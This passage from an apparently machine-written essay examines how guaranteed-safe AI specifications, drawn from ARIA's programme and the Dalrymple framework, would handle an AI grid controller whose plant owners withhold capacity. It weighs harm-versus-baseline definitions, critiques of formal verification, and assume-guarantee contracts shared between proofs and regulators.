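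The predictability criterion leads to a similar answer. In the four-unit example, raising the price cap by £2 can almost double the price. This jump does not fail the criterion as written, which covers sensitivity to initial conditions and not to rules. But the same grid data fit two equilibria, so a model cannot predict whether firm A or firm B will raise the price. The most that each firm can withdraw is much easier to predict, because its plants set the limit.

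The thesis also asks for an absence of bias or a plan to reduce it. It warns that models of crime or social outcomes can encode bias in their structure as well as their parameters. A model of manipulation trained on enforcement cases would have this problem, since it would learn only about the schemes that regulators noticed.

These questions belonged to the programme's early applications work. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams in its call for proposals, and the plan in the thesis was for such teams to draft models and specifications by hand. A team drafting a specification for dispatch would have had to decide whether to treat declared capacity as true or as a claim that could be false.

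### Harm compared with doing nothing

The thesis gives one sample specification in full. Slightly simplified, it reads:

P(someone is harmed under AIController and would not be harmed under DoNothing) < 10⁻⁴.

Ammann's revised thesis keeps the idea as an example. On a grid, using the same offers in both cases can badly understate the risk.

Suppose A1 breaks down in 1% of hours and no other unit ever fails. Firm A declares both its units available under the existing operator, but withdraws A2 under the AI controller to earn a premium for emergency power. If the model uses the existing declarations in both cases, nobody loses supply in either and the estimated probability is zero. When firm A's response is included, customers lose supply in 1% of hours under the AI controller and never under the existing operator, so the true probability is a hundred times the limit.

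To correct this, the modeller should hold weather, fuel costs and private contracts fixed across the two cases and calculate the offers separately for each. The offers under the new controller matter most to the comparison, but they are harder to calculate and less certain because no records of them exist.

"Do nothing" should also mean something different here, namely leaving the existing operator in charge. If it meant that nobody dispatched the plants, the grid would fail and almost everyone would be harmed in the comparison case. Hardly anyone could then be worse off under the AI, so even a very bad controller would pass.

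If "harmed" includes losing money, the specification becomes almost impossible to meet, because any change of controller will raise someone's bill or reduce some owner's revenue. Firm A would count as harmed if a better controller took away its £5,400 gain from overpricing. The August 2024 version uses "injured" as its example of a condition to define, which suggests physical harm but does not exclude other kinds.

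Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a more flexible definition, under which an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and an alternative event would have produced a better outcome. If firm A's default is its honest earnings of £1,200 an hour and the customers' default is paying £6,000, then customers are harmed by paying £15,000, but firm A is not harmed by losing the proceeds of manipulation. The definition works, but someone has to choose the defaults, which amounts to deciding what a fair price is.

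### How far the critics' objections apply

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered errors in the code, not the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. Similarly, a proof based on declared capacity would show that the software handles the declarations correctly, but not that they are true.

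Dickson also doubted that anyone could confirm that a proof describes the machine in front of them, and concluded that such guarantees would need intensive, continuous inspection. This is a serious objection for a grid with hundreds of privately owned plants. Ammann's revised thesis treats a version of it as an open problem, since a regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in question.

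One reader replied that Dickson had criticised a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. Dickson discussed simulating whole human bodies to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless. The reply applies well to withdrawals, because showing that the grid can survive the loss of 40 MW doesn't require simulating a trader's mind.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework paper, replied in the discussion of Dickson's essay on LessWrong that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify existing ones. He wanted proofs that a specified class of adversaries cannot break specified safety criteria, and he included social mechanisms among the things to protect from manipulation. This approach suits markets better than biology because the operator and regulator can change a market's rules. For example, they can put enough generating plant under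 the operator's control to ensure that a bound on withdrawals holds.

Another participant distinguished between proving that a program does what its designer wants and proving that it harms nothing elsewhere. The second proof requires listing every way the program could harm the rest of the world. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, makes a related criticism of proposals that would need modelling far beyond current microbiology. A limit on misreporting has a milder form of this problem because a firm may profit from gas trades or financial contracts that the grid model leaves out. The critics' case is therefore strong against the misreporting specification and much weaker against the withdrawal specification.

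### Dividing the work between proof and regulator

An assume-guarantee contract states the conditions a component relies on and what it guarantees if they hold. A grid controller's contract might guarantee that the grid remains N-1 secure if owners withdraw no more than 40 MW in total. Certificates in Dalrymple's thesis have much the same form, with a precondition and a range for the probability of the outcome. Engineers can also use such contracts to prove a large system safe one part at a time. Ammann's reading list includes a 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers on combining stability proofs in this way.

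With the contract, the verifier does not have to predict the owners' behaviour, but someone else has to ensure that the assumption holds. If the grid fails with probability at most p when the assumption holds, and the assumption fails with probability q, the overall risk of grid failure is at most p + q. With p at 0.0001 and q at 0.01, that limit is 0.0101. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the assumption fails, so a certificate that reported only p would be seriously misleading.

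| Assumption about owners | Who can enforce it | Main tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| They withdraw no more than W | Operator | Direct control of some plants | Cost |
| Their plants can deliver what they declare | Operator | Metering and unannounced tests | Few tests of plants that rarely run |
| Running does not lose them money | Rule-maker | Compensation promised in advance | Needs estimates of cost |
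| They do not profit elsewhere from a shortage | Regulator | Access to trading records | Usually acts afterwards |

Direct control can make q very small. A fine only changes what an owner expects to earn, so the operator has to estimate how often someone will break the rule anyway. The proof should therefore rely on direct control where a single breach could cut off customers, and leave overcharging to fines. If a regulator has to prove intent to impose a fine, it can do so without the verifier having to define intent mathematically.

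The promises can also become circular. Owners may agree to run only if the operator will pay their costs, while the operator can run the market normally only if enough owners offer. In June 2022 many owners stayed out, partly because compensation was uncertain, and AEMO suspended the market. Someone has to make the first promise without conditions. A compensation rule that is clear before the shortage begins would provide that promise in a way that a later claims process would not.

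Stating the assumptions also helps assign responsibility. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that regulators and the public can challenge the premises of a safety case once developers have to write them down. Suppose the contract assumes that owners will withdraw at most 40 MW, and the grid fails. If they withdrew 60 MW, investigators would start with the owners and whoever chose the 40 MW limit. If they withdrew 30 MW, investigators would start with the controller.

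ARIA's theses, the framework paper and SAGEflex's main published method do not model power-plant owners who bid for profit, though other researchers may have done so. The 2024 thesis uses game theory, but the players are those deciding how to develop advanced AI. According to SAGEflex's project page, central dispatch is difficult because of computation and communication.

Ammann comes closer to the subject in the revised thesis, which suggests using mechanism design to help groups choose acceptable levels of risk. Power companies would be among those groups and could also answer strategically. Firm P, which becomes pivotal under a 60 MW reserve requirement, would have a financial reason to argue for a stricter safety standard, even if the extra security was worth less to customers than it cost.
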